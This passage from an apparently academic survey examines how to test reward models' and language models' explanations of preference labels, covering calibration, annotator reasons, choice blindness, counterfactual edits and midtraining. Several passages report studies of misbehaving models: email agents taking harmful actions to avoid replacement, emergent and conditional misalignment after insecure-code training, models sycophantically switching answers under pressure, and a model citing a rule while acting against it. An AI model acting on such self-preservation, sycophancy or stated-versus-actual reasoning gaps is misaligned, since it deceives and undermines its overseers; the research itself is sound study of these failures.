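Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro merge three annotators' comments into one explanation and told it to favour objective errors over matters of taste. Two of their benchmarks had no comments, so Gemini-3-Pro wrote an explanation from only the responses and the label. On one of these, the correlation with later chatbot performance was 0.963, slightly higher than on HelpSteer3. How well a reward model matches a sensible explanation evidently predicts how useful it will be, even if no human gave that explanation, so the correlation is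 not evidence that the explanations capture why people chose as they did.

Lai and colleagues accept that several lines of reasoning can support the same label, but reply that advanced models rarely miss the reference explanation, which suggests that the logic is fairly objective. Language models may instead tend to produce the same respectable explanations. Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest rate of spurious correctness on HelpSteer3, 5.6%, but it had also written the reference explanations and graded the models' explanations against them.

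### Adding confidence to the score

These measures give the same credit to a model that is 95% sure of a reason and one that is 30% sure. Recall also encourages models to pad their answers. When Chen and colleagues removed the limit on how many claims could earn credit, their model listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

A proper score would fix both problems. For each pair of responses, researchers could fix a list of candidate points and ask the model how likely the annotator's comments are to include each one. The Brier score would then compare those probabilities with the comments. Suppose there are five candidate points and the annotator made two of them. A model that gives every point 90% gets

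(2 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 5 = 0.49,

while a model that gives every point 40% gets

(2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16) / 5 = 0.24,

which is better because lower Brier scores are better. Both models listed everything the annotator mentioned, so recall can't tell them apart.

Someone other than the model has to write the list of reasons, because the model could otherwise fill it with absurd ones, give each of them 0%, and earn a perfect score. Damani and colleagues had to close this loophole when they rewarded calibrated answers. The list can't consist only of the annotator's own points either, because then every entry would be true. A better list would mix points that various annotators made about the pair with plausible points that nobody made.

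If the annotator's comment half matches a candidate point, researchers can enter 0.5 as the outcome, and the Brier score remains proper. But the model then scores best on average by reporting the expected degree of match, which is not the same as the probability of a match.

### One label, several reasons

Merging three annotators' comments hides any differences between their reasons. The best evidence on how common such differences are comes from *natural language inference*, a task in which people read two sentences and decide whether the first makes the second true, false or neither. Researchers have collected several people's reasons for the same label in this task, although the labels are not preference labels.

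Jiang and colleagues built LiveNLI, a dataset with 1,415 explanations for 122 items. In one item, a speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the second sentence reads "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators marked the second sentence as false, one because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer, and the other because someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer. Jiang and colleagues found 16 instances of this within-label variation, where annotators choose the same label for different reasons, in about 13% of the items. They had chosen 110 of the 122 items because earlier annotators disagreed about the label, so 13% is not an estimate for ordinary data.

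*LITEX* (2025) gives a much higher figure. It sorts explanations into eight categories, such as word meaning, information the first sentence doesn't mention, and everyday knowledge. Of 1,002 items with at least three explanations each, 613 (61%) had explanations from more than one category for the same label. The figure is higher partly because the categories pick up smaller differences, and partly because people wrote these explanations for a label that was already fixed. The 61% measures how often a label can be justified in several ways, which may be more often than people reach it in several ways.

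In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same categories to explanations from people who had chosen the labels themselves. They used LiveNLI and VariErr, the second of which has 500 items and four annotators. The table gives the chance that two annotators' explanations of the same item fall into the same category.

| Labels from four annotators | VariErr | LiveNLI |
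|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 76% | 62% |
| Three agree | 60% | 56% |
| Two against two | 56% | 60% |
| Two agree, the others each differ | 50% | 54% |

In LiveNLI, the fact that all four annotators chose the same label is very weak evidence that they had the same kind of reason. Label agreement is stronger evidence in VariErr, but when the labels are unanimous, about a quarter of the pairs of explanations still differ in category.

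These figures also affect how to read the top score of 0.4 for rationale consistency, which is best compared with the share of the human points that another expert would recover. If experts differ about preferences as much as these annotators differ about sentences, nobody could score close to 1, and 0.4 may be a better score than it seems.

Hong and colleagues also found that individual annotators had strong habits in how they explained their labels. One LiveNLI annotator relied on knowledge about how the world usually works in 54% of explanations, and another did so in 16%. A model given the annotator's identity could use such habits to predict stated reasons. But the habits may not reflect how annotators choose labels, because two people can choose a label in the same way and differ in what they think is worth writing down.

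### Calibrating to a population of annotators

If a model doesn't know who gave a label, it should predict the distribution of reasons among everyone who would give that label. A 55% probability that an annotator chose A for its accuracy is then correct if 55% of the annotators who choose A do so for that reason.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) study the same problem for labels in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. Developers usually calibrate a classifier against the majority label, which pushes its confidence in that label towards 100% even when only 70% of people chose it. In a simulation with one cluster of such items, calibrating against majority labels lowered the error measured against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error measured against the labels of randomly drawn annotators from 6.26% to 9.64%. Merging several annotators' comments into one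 reference explanation could similarly remove minority reasons, so that a model would score best by being too sure of the majority's.

The remedy is to keep the individual annotations and score the model with a proper scoring rule, so that it does best by giving each label a probability equal to the share of annotators who choose it. One person's label is a noisy sample from that distribution, but the noise averages out over many items. Tao and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, where each item has 100 labels.

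| Labels used to calibrate the model RoBERTa-Large | Calibration error against the annotators |
|---|---|
| Majority label | 10.55% |
| All 100 labels | 3.22% |
| One randomly chosen label per item | 2.82% |

One label per item was enough because the correction adjusted only a single number, the temperature, which controls how confident all the predictions are. A more flexible correction might need more labels. Still, the result suggests that researchers collecting reasons on a limited budget could check calibration against a population by asking one randomly chosen annotator about each of many pairs, instead of asking ten annotators about a few.

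A forecast can be calibrated to a population and still give little information about the person who gave the label. Suppose half the annotators always go by accuracy and the other half by length. A model that gives each reason a 50% probability is calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A model that identified the annotator's kind correctly nine times out of ten, and gave its guess a 90% probability, would also be calibrated but would have a better expected score of 0.09.

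Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, trained a model on VariErr that, given one of the four annotators to imitate, predicts that person's labels and writes an explanation as that person would. The better of two versions matched an annotator's exact set of labels 92.4% of the time. Its explanations had an average semantic similarity of 0.53 to the annotator's own, where 1 means identical. Hong and colleagues found the same similarity between explanations from different VariErr annotators who agreed on the label. The comparison is rough because the two studies may not have measured similarity in the same way, but the model's explanations don't appear to be closer to the annotator's own than those of another annotator who chose the same label.

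### Explaining a choice one did not make

Annotators' stated reasons can serve as a standard only if they resemble the actual ones, and psychologists have doubted for decades that they do. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts two classic experiments. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson described asking people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but they never mentioned position and explained their choices by differences that did not exist. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues had people choose between photographs of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed reasons for preferring a face they had rejected, an effect known as *choice blindness*.

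Wu repeated the experiment with AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for a justification showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. One participant had chosen an answer about how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus. When shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

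| What the justification described | Number of swapped trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% |
| The response the participant had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The response the participant had rejected | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

The justifications for undetected swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write, so filtering by length or writing time could not remove them.

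Wu also tested whether language models could take the annotators' place. After each of 15 models had compared two responses, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other one and asked it to elaborate. The model's original answer was still in the conversation. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. When the original answer contained only the choice and no reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the claim in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%. Three other models also accepted it significantly more often, but six still corrected it almost every time.

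Social pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, the median model switched in 91.4% of trials. A model that changes its choice this easily is a poor source of reference reasons, though newer models may switch less often.

### What the swaps do and don't prove

The 91% failure rate is less damaging to stated reasons than it sounds, because participants clearly justified the wrong response in only 42 of the 200 trials. In 69, they described their original choice even though the other response was on the screen. Excluding reported swaps and generic comments, 62% of the justifications described the original choice. Language models did most of the sorting, and Wu says that more human checking would help. People had evidently kept some memory of what they chose, but remembering what a response said is easier than knowing why one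 preferred it. The people in the stocking experiment, for example, could presumably have described the pair they picked.

Another objection is that the swap created a reason instead of exposing a false one. An annotator who trusts the page will find merits in the response it shows. In ordinary annotation the page shows the response they chose, so the same habit produces an explanation of the right response. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swaps affected people's later choices of faces and their voting intentions, which fits the idea that people can form a preference while explaining it.

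This objection is a better defense of annotators' labels than of their explanations. Anyone can look at a response and find merits in it. If annotators explain their labels that way, their stated reasons are guesses, made with little more information than a language model has. A model that matched those reasons perfectly would have learned to guess as people do, and we still wouldn't know whether the guesses were right about why the annotators chose their labels.

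Expert annotators may be more reliable. Wu's participants were judging unfamiliar text with little at stake, and they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of them may have had no strong reason to report. An expert who ran two programs and saw one crash has a reason that is easy to remember and for others to check. Experts would probably notice more swaps, though Wu did not test this. But confirming the crash doesn't show that it decided the label. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* were experts too, and their preferences still depended heavily on length, for reasons that can't be determined from their labels.

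Recording more of the annotation process would help more than getting better explanations from annotators. Wu suggests having annotators commit to explicit criteria before they choose. An annotation platform could also log whether someone opened a source or ran the code. Such a log could disprove some stated reasons, such as when an annotator claims to have checked a citation but never opened it, though it couldn't prove that a reason is true.

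Asking people to review explanations is less useful for this purpose. Sarumi and colleagues describe a second round of annotation for VariErr, in which annotators judged whether each explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label. This kind of review can catch weak arguments and slips, but not a false account of someone's motives, because a false account can still support the label.

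### A stated reason as evidence

Annotators' stated reasons can be informative even if they are not reliable enough to serve as the standard. In the running example, after the annotator chooses the longer and more accurate response, the probabilities are 55% for accuracy, 33% for length and 12% for careless clicking. Suppose that, when asked for their reason, everyone who judged by accuracy says so, half of those who judged by length admit it and the other half cite accuracy, and all careless annotators cite accuracy. Then 84% of annotators will say "accuracy", although only 55% judged by it.

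A model trained with a proper scoring rule on these answers would learn to assign 84% probability to accuracy as the reason. It would look perfectly calibrated, even though accuracy is the actual reason only 55% of the time. A model that correctly assigned 55% would get a worse score.

With Bayes' rule, we can use an annotator's answer as evidence without assuming it is true. Under the same assumptions, an answer of "accuracy" raises the probability that accuracy was the actual reason from 55% to 66%. An answer of "length" raises the probability that length was the reason to 100%, because we assume nobody cites length unless it was their reason. Unflattering answers are therefore more informative than respectable ones. These figures depend on how often people with each actual reason misreport it. To estimate those rates, researchers need cases in which they know the actual reason.

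## Tests with known reasons and new choices

Researchers can know the reason for a label if they choose it themselves. They pick a rule, such as "prefer the longer response", have a simulated or instructed annotator label pairs by it, and show the model the labels but not the rule. The rule is a *planted reason*, and it gives researchers a correct answer to check the model's against, which ordinary labels don't provide.

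### Planting a rule

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind that uses flight choices. A simulated traveller gives hidden weights to departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so there are at most 625 possible sets of weights. The traveller always prefers the flight with the highest weighted sum. In each of five rounds, a language model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller prefers. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models without special training often default to simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

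The weights are the reason for every choice. Because everything is simulated, researchers can also calculate the exact posterior over the weights, which gives them a second standard. In the running example, a model that gives accuracy 55% after the first label has done the right thing even if the planted reason was length. Judged against the planted reason, it needs many trials for the luck to average out. Judged against the exact posterior, it needs only one. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

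KL = Σ p(reason) × log₂(p(reason) / q(reason)),

where p is the exact posterior and q is the model's distribution. It is 0 only when the two match. A model that answered 90% accuracy, 5% length and 5% careless clicking would be 0.66 bits away from the correct 55%, 33% and 12%. The two standards agree in the long run, because the divergence is exactly the log score that the model loses on average, compared with the exact posterior, when the planted reasons serve as the answer key.

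In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used the flight task to compare two versions of the model Gemma-2 9B, one trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other on the travellers' true choices. They also estimated each version's beliefs about the weights with *linear probes*, simple formulas that compute a quantity from a model's internal activity.

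| Measure | Trained on the Bayesian assistant | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Same recommendation as the assistant (chance is 33%) | 84% | 69% |
| Divergence of beliefs after four rounds | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Divergence of beliefs after five rounds | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that a model can make the right recommendation from wrong beliefs. In their data, the accuracy of a model's decoded beliefs did not significantly predict how close its choices came to the assistant's. The version trained on true choices also carried information about the traveller that it did not use in its recommendations. A test that scored only recommendations would have missed these findings, so for preference labels, researchers could ask the model for its probabilities over the reasons and score those directly.

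### Simulation-based calibration

Statisticians have a general procedure for checking whether a method's probabilities over hidden causes are right, called *simulation-based calibration*. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) set out its modern form. Applied to the running example, it works like this:

1. Draw a reason from the prior, so accuracy comes up 50% of the time, length 30% and careless clicking 20%.
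2. Simulate the label that an annotator with this reason would give the first pair. Response A gets the label 90% of the time under accuracy or length, and 50% of the time under careless clicking.
3. Show the model the pair and the label, but not the reason, and record the probability it gives to each reason.
4. Repeat the first three steps thousands of times.
5. Gather all the occasions on which the model gave a reason roughly the same probability, say 55%, and check that this reason was the planted one about 55% of the time.

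*How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?* (2024) states the standard in step 5 for competing statistical models, which play the same role as the candidate list here. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) describes a weaker check, in which the model's average probabilities over all simulations should equal the prior. In the example, a correct model assigns accuracy a probability of 55% when the label is A and 28% when it is B. The average is 0.82 × 0.55 + 0.18 × 0.28 = 0.50, which matches the prior.

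A model that ignores the labels passes both checks. If it reports 50%, 30% and 20% every time, its average equals the prior, and accuracy is the planted reason in half the cases where the model gives it 50%. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, show that simulation-based calibration can catch this failure, provided that the quantities tested depend on the data as well as on the hidden cause. Many researchers had thought it never could. In the example, carrying out step 5 separately for each label is enough. When the simulated annotator chooses B, careless clicking is the planted reason 56% of the time, so a model that still reports 20% for it fails.

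When annotators care about several things at once, their reasons are described by weights rather than a list, and the procedure tests those weights using ranks. Researchers draw a true weight for length, simulate labels from it, and take 99 samples of the weight from the model's posterior. The rank is the number of samples that fall below the true weight. If the model is right, every rank from 0 to 99 is equally likely. If it is overconfident, its samples are too close together, and the true weight lies above or below nearly all of them too often. Modrák and colleagues break ties at random, which lets the same method handle lists.

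Researchers have to simulate each reason at the frequency given by the model's prior. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior, not for any single true value. If researchers made length the reason every time, even a good model would assign length a probability of only 33% after the label A, and would look badly underconfident.

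This repetition takes a lot of computation with traditional methods, which have to start a new calculation for each simulated dataset. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) notes that a neural network trained once to produce posteriors can run hundreds of checks with little computation. A language model that reads a pair and writes down probabilities has the same advantage.

A model that passes has handled the simulated annotators correctly, but Modrák and colleagues state that the method cannot reveal a mismatch between the simulation and the process that produced the real data. Suppose that 20% of real annotators go by accuracy, 60% go by length and 20% click carelessly. They still choose A on the first pair 82% of the time, as the simulation predicts, because accuracy and length lead to the same label. But when one of them chooses A, the reason is accuracy 22% of the time, rather than the 55% the model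 infers. The model would pass every simulated test and correctly predict how often these annotators choose A, while being 33 points too confident that accuracy was the reason.

*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations to check whether the inference works given the observed data, instead of across everything the prior allows. This would help when a model does well on most datasets but badly on the observed one. The simulated annotators still follow the model's own assumptions, though, so the check could miss the error described in the last paragraph.

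### Planting a rule in people

Tests can include real human behaviour by using annotators who have been instructed how to label. In one experiment from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people learned to compare clips of behaviour in a simple grid world by either adding up the visible rewards or judging each decision by its regret, as in Knox and colleagues' model. Their labels fitted the taught rule significantly better than a control group's labels did (p < 0.01).

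People told to use a rule may not follow it every time, even if their labels fit it better as a result, so the rule is only probably the reason for any given label. Researchers could estimate this probability by adding pairs where the rule gives an obvious answer. If people told to choose the longer response do so on 95% of these pairs, a few labels in the answer key probably have some other cause.

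An instructed reason may also affect labels differently from a natural one. An annotator told to prefer longer answers may compare line counts, whereas one who likes long answers without realising it may respond only to large differences. A model could learn to recognise the first kind of annotator and still miss the second. Instructed annotators are also little help in estimating how often people misreport their reasons, because someone told to judge by length knows it and has no cause to hide it.

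### Predicting the next choice

Researchers can't observe an ordinary annotator's reason for a label, but they can test a model's prediction of the annotator's next label. In the earlier example, where the real annotators mostly go by length, a model that assumes the original proportions predicts that 58% of them will choose the accurate response on a discriminating pair. Only 34% will, so a modest number of labels on such pairs would reveal a mistake that no amount of simulation could.

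Researchers can work out in advance how much a pair is likely to teach them about one annotator's reason:

expected information = entropy over reasons now − average entropy after the new label.

After the first label in the running example, the entropy is 1.37 bits. On a discriminating pair, there is a 59% chance that the annotator chooses the accurate response, which would lower the entropy to 0.78 bits, and a 41% chance that they choose the longer one, which would lower it to 1.14. The average is 0.93, so the expected information is about 0.44 bits. Another pair of the original kind would yield about 0.07. (The 0.44 is the mutual information from the first section, which is the same in both directions.)

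Collecting more of the original pairs can't make up the difference. Even unlimited pairs would show only whether the annotator clicks carelessly, which accounts for 0.53 of the 1.37 bits of uncertainty. The other 0.84 bits come from not knowing whether the annotator favors accuracy or length, which those pairs can't resolve.

*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) uses this kind of calculation in conversation. A language model proposes questions for a user along with plausible answers, and the system calculates how each answer would change its estimate of what the user wants. A language model could propose pairs of responses in the same way. But the calculation covers only the reasons on the system's candidate list, so the system will never choose a pair in order to test for a missing reason. Including some randomly chosen pairs would be a sensible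 precaution.

To test a model, researchers show it some of an annotator's labels, record its forecasts for new pairs before anyone labels them, and score the forecasts with the Brier or log score. A score is hard to interpret on its own, so the table compares the expected Brier scores (lower is better) of three forecasters on new annotators drawn in the original proportions. Each forecast is the probability that the annotator chooses A in the familiar pair, or the accurate response in the discriminating pair.

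| Forecaster | Familiar pair | Brier score | Discriminating pair | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability over the three reasons | 82% | 0.15 | 58% | 0.24 |
| Reward model that learned accuracy | 82% | 0.15 | 82% | 0.30 |
| Reward model that learned length | 82% | 0.15 | 18% | 0.40 |

Developers should report scores on the two kinds of pair separately. If only one test pair in twenty were discriminating, the advantage of spreading probability over the reasons instead of having learned accuracy would shrink from 0.06 to 0.003 in a combined score, and a developer would probably attribute it to noise.

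The forecasts should also cover more than one choice by the same person. Suppose half the annotators go by accuracy and half by length, each with 90% reliability. On any discriminating pair, this group chooses the accurate response 50% of the time, and so would a group of careless clickers, so a forecast of 50% is calibrated for both. But on two such pairs, an annotator in the mixed group makes the same kind of choice 82% of the time, compared with 50% for a careless clicker. A forecaster that has identified the mixed group's reasons correctly will therefore change its second forecast after seeing an annotator's first choice.

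Good scores on such pairs are the best evidence available from labels alone, but they don't fully validate the reasons. Models that divide their probability differently among reasons with the same predictions will get the same score, as with the two models with opposite views of the code reviewer. More varied test pairs can separate some of these reasons, but not those that predict the same choice on every possible pair.

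A bad score is ambiguous too. The test assumes that people label the new answers for the same reasons as the earlier ones, but they may check the facts in short answers and not in long ones. The model may then have been right about the reason for each earlier label, and wrong only in predicting that the same reason would apply to the new ones.

### Editing the item

A new pair usually differs from the old one in topic, tone and much else, so a changed label could have several causes. Editing the original pair keeps everything except the edit fixed. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) introduced CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that uses this kind of editing on a large scale. CHIVE tests explanations of what language models do, not of human labels, but in both cases nobody can observe the true cause.

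CHIVE has four steps:

1. Sample 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts.
2. Have an investigator, usually the model Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have the investigator run 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, samples new responses, and measures the change in how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have an independent judge score how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

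In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to describe code containing a function that returns random numbers. It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names, "max" and "min", had evidently misled the model, because the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

Karvonen and colleagues rely on measured results rather than the written explanations, since many explanations probably omit a cause or are partly wrong about one. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by at most 15. They exclude claims in between. For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims. The researchers balanced true and false claims and removed those with a vague mechanism,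 an effect that didn't reproduce, or an edit that changed several things at once, which left 1,294.

They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to read the original exchange and give the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read the target model's internal activity. These tools had helped researchers find behaviours deliberately trained into a model, but they did not help here. Across all the settings tried on Gemma, they changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour. But when an edit did change the behaviour, the output of one of the tools named the feature as the cause for only 0.6% of claims. Explanations of labels have the same problem, because knowing that response A is longer and that the annotator chose it does not show that length affected the choice.

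Karvonen and colleagues also trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 on new claims. They improved on a different test too, in which the prompt contains a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the model has to say whether its answer would change without the hint. These gains may not reflect self-knowledge, because in a separate comparison a model trained on data about another model predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. Training the models to write explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the claims, but misled strong ones with confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

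Opus 4.8 gave probabilities, but the main measures were accuracy and AUROC, which don't test calibration. One could compute Brier scores from the same data. But good calibration on these claims would be only weak evidence of calibration on edits in general, because the selection removed the intermediate effects and fixed the share of true claims at about half.

The same logic applies to human annotators. In the running example, researchers could shorten response A to the length of B while keeping its facts. Suppose that annotators who go by accuracy still choose A 90% of the time, while those who go by length now choose it 50% of the time because the lengths are equal. The share who choose A falls from 82% to 70%. Each annotator who goes by length becomes 40 points less likely to choose A, so the 12-point drop implies that 30% of annotators go by length, which is the correct share.

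This test is harder to run on people. A model can answer the same prompt 30 times without remembering its earlier answers, but a person who has just judged a pair will remember it. Researchers would have to randomly assign the two versions to different people, so they would learn about the group instead of the individual. The same 12-point drop could arise if a few annotators gave length a lot of weight or if every annotator gave it a little. To tell these cases apart, each person would need to judge many edited pairs on different subjects.

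The effects are also likely to be smaller. By CHIVE's thresholds, a 12-point drop counts as no effect, even though in this example it comes from a reason that three in ten annotators have. Researchers would need nearly 200 annotators for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level.

Editing one feature without changing others is also difficult. Shortening a legal memo may remove the edge cases that made it thorough, and then nobody can tell whether the lawyers preferred the original for its length or its content. Karvonen and colleagues lost about a tenth of their claims to edits that changed more than one thing, and preference data often has features that are hard to separate.

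Some reasons lie in the annotator, so editing the response cannot change them. Researchers can still change what the annotator knows, for example by marking a citation as invented and asking for a new label. Karvonen and colleagues observe that claims about what a model believed often imply a prediction. Saying that a model thought a forbidden action was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have refrained if it had known the action was forbidden. Similarly, saying that an annotator trusted a false citation implies that they would have judged the answer differently had they known it was false, which researchers can check.

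### The reason a trained model adopts

The same approach can show what a model has learned from ambiguous training data. *Model spec midtraining* adds a stage between general pretraining and later training on examples of good behaviour, in which the model trains on documents about how it should behave and why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of Llama 3.1-8B different documents about cheese. One set attributed the model's preferences to affordability, and the other to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

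Both reasons fit the cheese conversations, but the two copies behaved differently on new subjects. The copy that had read about affordability preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the other copy expressed more pro-American political opinions. Li and colleagues also applied the method to email agents that discover they are about to be replaced and could do harm to prevent it. With the documents and examples together, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% for one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% for another.

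It is less clear that the documents changed what the models learned from the cheese. Documents praising American things might make a model pro-American on their own. Li and colleagues did find a weaker effect from the documents alone. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, approximately repeated the experiment on six models and isolated the combined effect:

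(documents and cheese − cheese only) − (documents only − neither),

where each term is the strength of the value in the model's answers. With six models and two values, there were twelve results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five could not be distinguished from zero. For Llama, the effect was 0.16 for the American value and not significant for affordability. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent, which seems fair.

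The paper's own main experiment has a clearer design. A model first reads documents about dispatchers who either follow a charter of rules or maximise profit. It then trains on 8,192 examples in which it acts as a dispatcher picking a crew for a trading voyage, and the charter and profit favour the same crew. The test uses voyages on which they favour different crews.

| Training examples | Read about the charter: follows the charter | Read about profit: maximises profit |
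|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90% | 92% |
| 2% favour the opposite motive | 13% | 46% |

Training on 164 discriminating examples overturned the effect of 190 million tokens of training in the document stage. This is a problem for anyone hoping to instil a motive with documents, but it also shows that a few discriminating cases can be more useful than thousands of ambiguous ones.

In conversation, the two charter models in the table showed about equal knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about equally often, but one followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, a model quoted the charter while reasoning but still chose the cheaper crew. A model's stated reason can therefore stay the same after the reason it acts on has been replaced.

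These tests show which reason a model has adopted, but they do not measure calibrated uncertainty about the reason behind its training data. A dispatcher can follow the charter on 90% of test voyages without assigning a 90% probability to the charter being what its trainers had in mind. It could be firmly committed to the charter but make occasional mistakes, or it could favour the charter unless following it costs too much. Baines and colleagues found signs of such a trade-off after the conflicting examples, when the model followed the charter less often as the charter's crew became more expensive. In the cheese experiment, the training conversations were identical, so evidence in them about why somebody preferred cream cheese can't explain the difference between the adopted reasons.

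### Explaining a reason away

Developers can also use candidate reasons to control what a model learns. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result about training a model on a reward while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The best possible outcome is

P_new(answer) ∝ P_old(answer) × exp(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and ∝ means "proportional to". If the reward combines several separate concepts, such as accuracy and length, and cᵢ is a score for how strongly the answer shows concept i, this becomes

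P_new(answer) ∝ P_old(answer) × Π cᵢ^(1/β).

Each concept multiplies the probability of the answers that show it. To *explain away* an unwanted concept u, one arranges for its factor to cancel. The most direct way is to subtract it from the reward:

new reward = reward − λ log c_u,

where λ sets how much of the concept to remove.

Suppose a model starts equally likely to give two answers, and β is 1. The accurate, short answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.3 for length, and the inaccurate, long answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. The products are 0.24 and 0.36, so after training the model gives the long answer 60% of the time. If λ is 1, the length scores cancel, and the model gives the accurate answer 67% of the time.

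Someone has to choose which concept the formula removes, and the formula assumes that the concepts are statistically independent. If thorough answers tend to be long, subtracting length also removes some of the reward for thoroughness. Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea by rewriting the data for 5% of training prompts to show an unwanted trait, such as overconfidence or excessive formality. Subtracting the trait from the reward substantially reduced the trait. Removing the words that expressed it from the training data was less reliable for traits that run through a whole answer.

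*Inoculation prompting* does something similar by changing the instructions that accompany the training examples. If a prompt asks for the unwanted trait, answers that show the trait become more probable before any training takes place:

log P_old(answer | question, prompt) − log P_old(answer | question) ≈ λ log c_u.

A model learns less of a trait from its training data when the prompt already explains that trait. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without a prompt, the model learned both habits. When the researchers gave every training example an instruction to always speak in Spanish, then removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. Training on the same answers with an instruction to use capitals had the opposite effect.

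Tan and colleagues applied the same method to *emergent misalignment*, in which training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced the wider bad behaviour on three datasets. A similar-looking prompt that did not mention the behaviour did not reduce it. The model also had to understand the prompt's relevance. When that relevance depended on an invented fact, the prompt worked only after the researchers had taught the model that fact. They suggest that inoculation makes the training examples less surprising, which puts less pressure on the model to change overall.

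However, the trait may remain under some conditions. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but badly when the prompt resembled the one used in training. Harmless prompts of a similar form could also set off the behaviour, even ones with the opposite meaning. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning.

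Diluting the bad examples with good ones had a similar result. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture that was 20% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to less than 1% of ordinary questions. With instructions to format its answers as Python strings, which made the questions look more like the coding examples, the rate rose to 22%. A test of which reason a model has adopted therefore has to include prompts that resemble the training data, because the model can act on one reason for those prompts and another for the rest.

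## Checks that use no observed reason

Planting a reason, editing an answer and collecting new labels all take time and money. It is cheaper to ask a model several related questions and check whether its answers are consistent. Researchers can also compare the model with another forecaster, or reward annotators for their stated reasons based on what other annotators say. None of these methods requires a record of why anyone gave a label.

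### Probabilities that have to agree

If exactly one reason on a candidate list is true, a model's probabilities for a pair have to satisfy three equations:

Σ p(reason) = 1, summed over the reasons

p(label) = Σ p(reason) × p(label | reason), summed over the reasons

p(reason) = Σ p(label) × p(reason | label), summed over the possible labels.

The last equation means that a model's own predictions can't imply that its confidence in a reason will rise on average. If they did, its confidence should already be higher.

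*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests the first equation and two related rules with *Dutch books*, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that accuracy was the reason and a 50% probability that it wasn't. A bettor using those probabilities should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if accuracy was the reason, and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it wasn't. The bettor would spend $1.10 on the two tickets and always get back $1.

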